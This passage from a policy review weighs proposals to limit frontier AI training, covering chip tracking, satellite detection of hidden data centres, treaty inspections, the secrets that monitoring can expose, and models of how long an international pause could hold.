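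The exemptions would recover only some of the benefits, because a general model's usefulness comes from helping with many different jobs. The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this sacrifice. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, or that AI would prevent other disasters, could reasonably refuse to make it.

### Finding the chips

AI chip production is easy to monitor because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider shipment tracking technically ready, but say there is no working prototype of a chip that can securely report its own location.

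Chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 may use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The table uses the same chip speed and 50 per cent utilisation as before:

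| H100s at one site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Chance of discovery from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Very low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Low |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | High, and concealment is difficult |

A hidden site just too small for satellites to recognise could break the institute's ban in little more than a day. The same site would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits much more capable models. As training methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection, and they would then have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before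 the tracking of new ones does.

For small sites, the treaty would rely on sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. It offers asylum to whistleblowers and requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. No single country can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafters expect each power's intelligence services to partly make up for this weakness.

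### Better monitoring exposes more

Inspectors who check a training run also learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. This is true even of the modest bargain that Daley described in August 2026, in which both sides only declare and monitor large runs. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, inspectors might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can expand its computing power and which sites do national security work.

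Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make this worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer a laboratory's research schedule from routine reports, and a rival country can store those reports and analyse them again years later with better AI. A country that fears this will provide less data. Its rival will then be less certain that the country is complying and will ask for more access, which increases the fear.

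Governments must also decide how much uncertainty to accept. In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. Opponents of a compute limit could likewise cite any hidden cluster they can imagine, whether or not it would be practical to build.

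The technical remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only the agreed information, for example whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and lets the inspected country check what other information left the facility. Daley reports that researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a complete system facing a hostile government. His argument, which relies mainly on nuclear history, shows that a more accurate sensor could make a government less willing to sign an agreement, but not that better monitoring must always reveal more. He still thinks compute is worth monitoring for now, though not as "a permanent proxy" for capability.

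### A closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. The paper lists 15 developments that could prevent this and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the development, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training already scatters many copies of the weights across different chips, so a country that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copies survived. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run it, and those clusters could be very small.

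There may be no clear warning before it is too late, so Barnett recommends some less drastic steps now. Governments would find out where chips are, keep chip production concentrated, and encourage small companies to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The argument's weakness is that a deadline no one can see always seems close, so it doesn't help a government decide when to act. But tracking chips would help with several policies short of a ban, which makes the recommendations easier to accept than the institute's treaty.

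Even a successful pause could become less stable with time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, with a five-year pause in frontier development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to ask how long such a pause could last if total compute kept growing. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. If compute doubles every six months, the follower would need only 5.7 months two years into the pause.

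As the number of chips grows during a pause, the leader has less time to detect cheating and respond, so both sides need more monitoring. Gan calculates that after about 19 months, this monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be about 32 months. These dates are only illustrative because the inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, but the need for monitoring should increase in any pause that allows the number of chips to keep growing.

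This is a good reason to combine a per-run threshold with a limit on chip production. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *AI 2040* has a fallback for consumer chips if production were heading for about twice the current level. Governments might then cap the total and issue tradable permits, redesign the chips so they could not train AI, or do both. Gan's calculation counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it may expose, so two suspicious governments might give up on a pause sooner than the model predicts.
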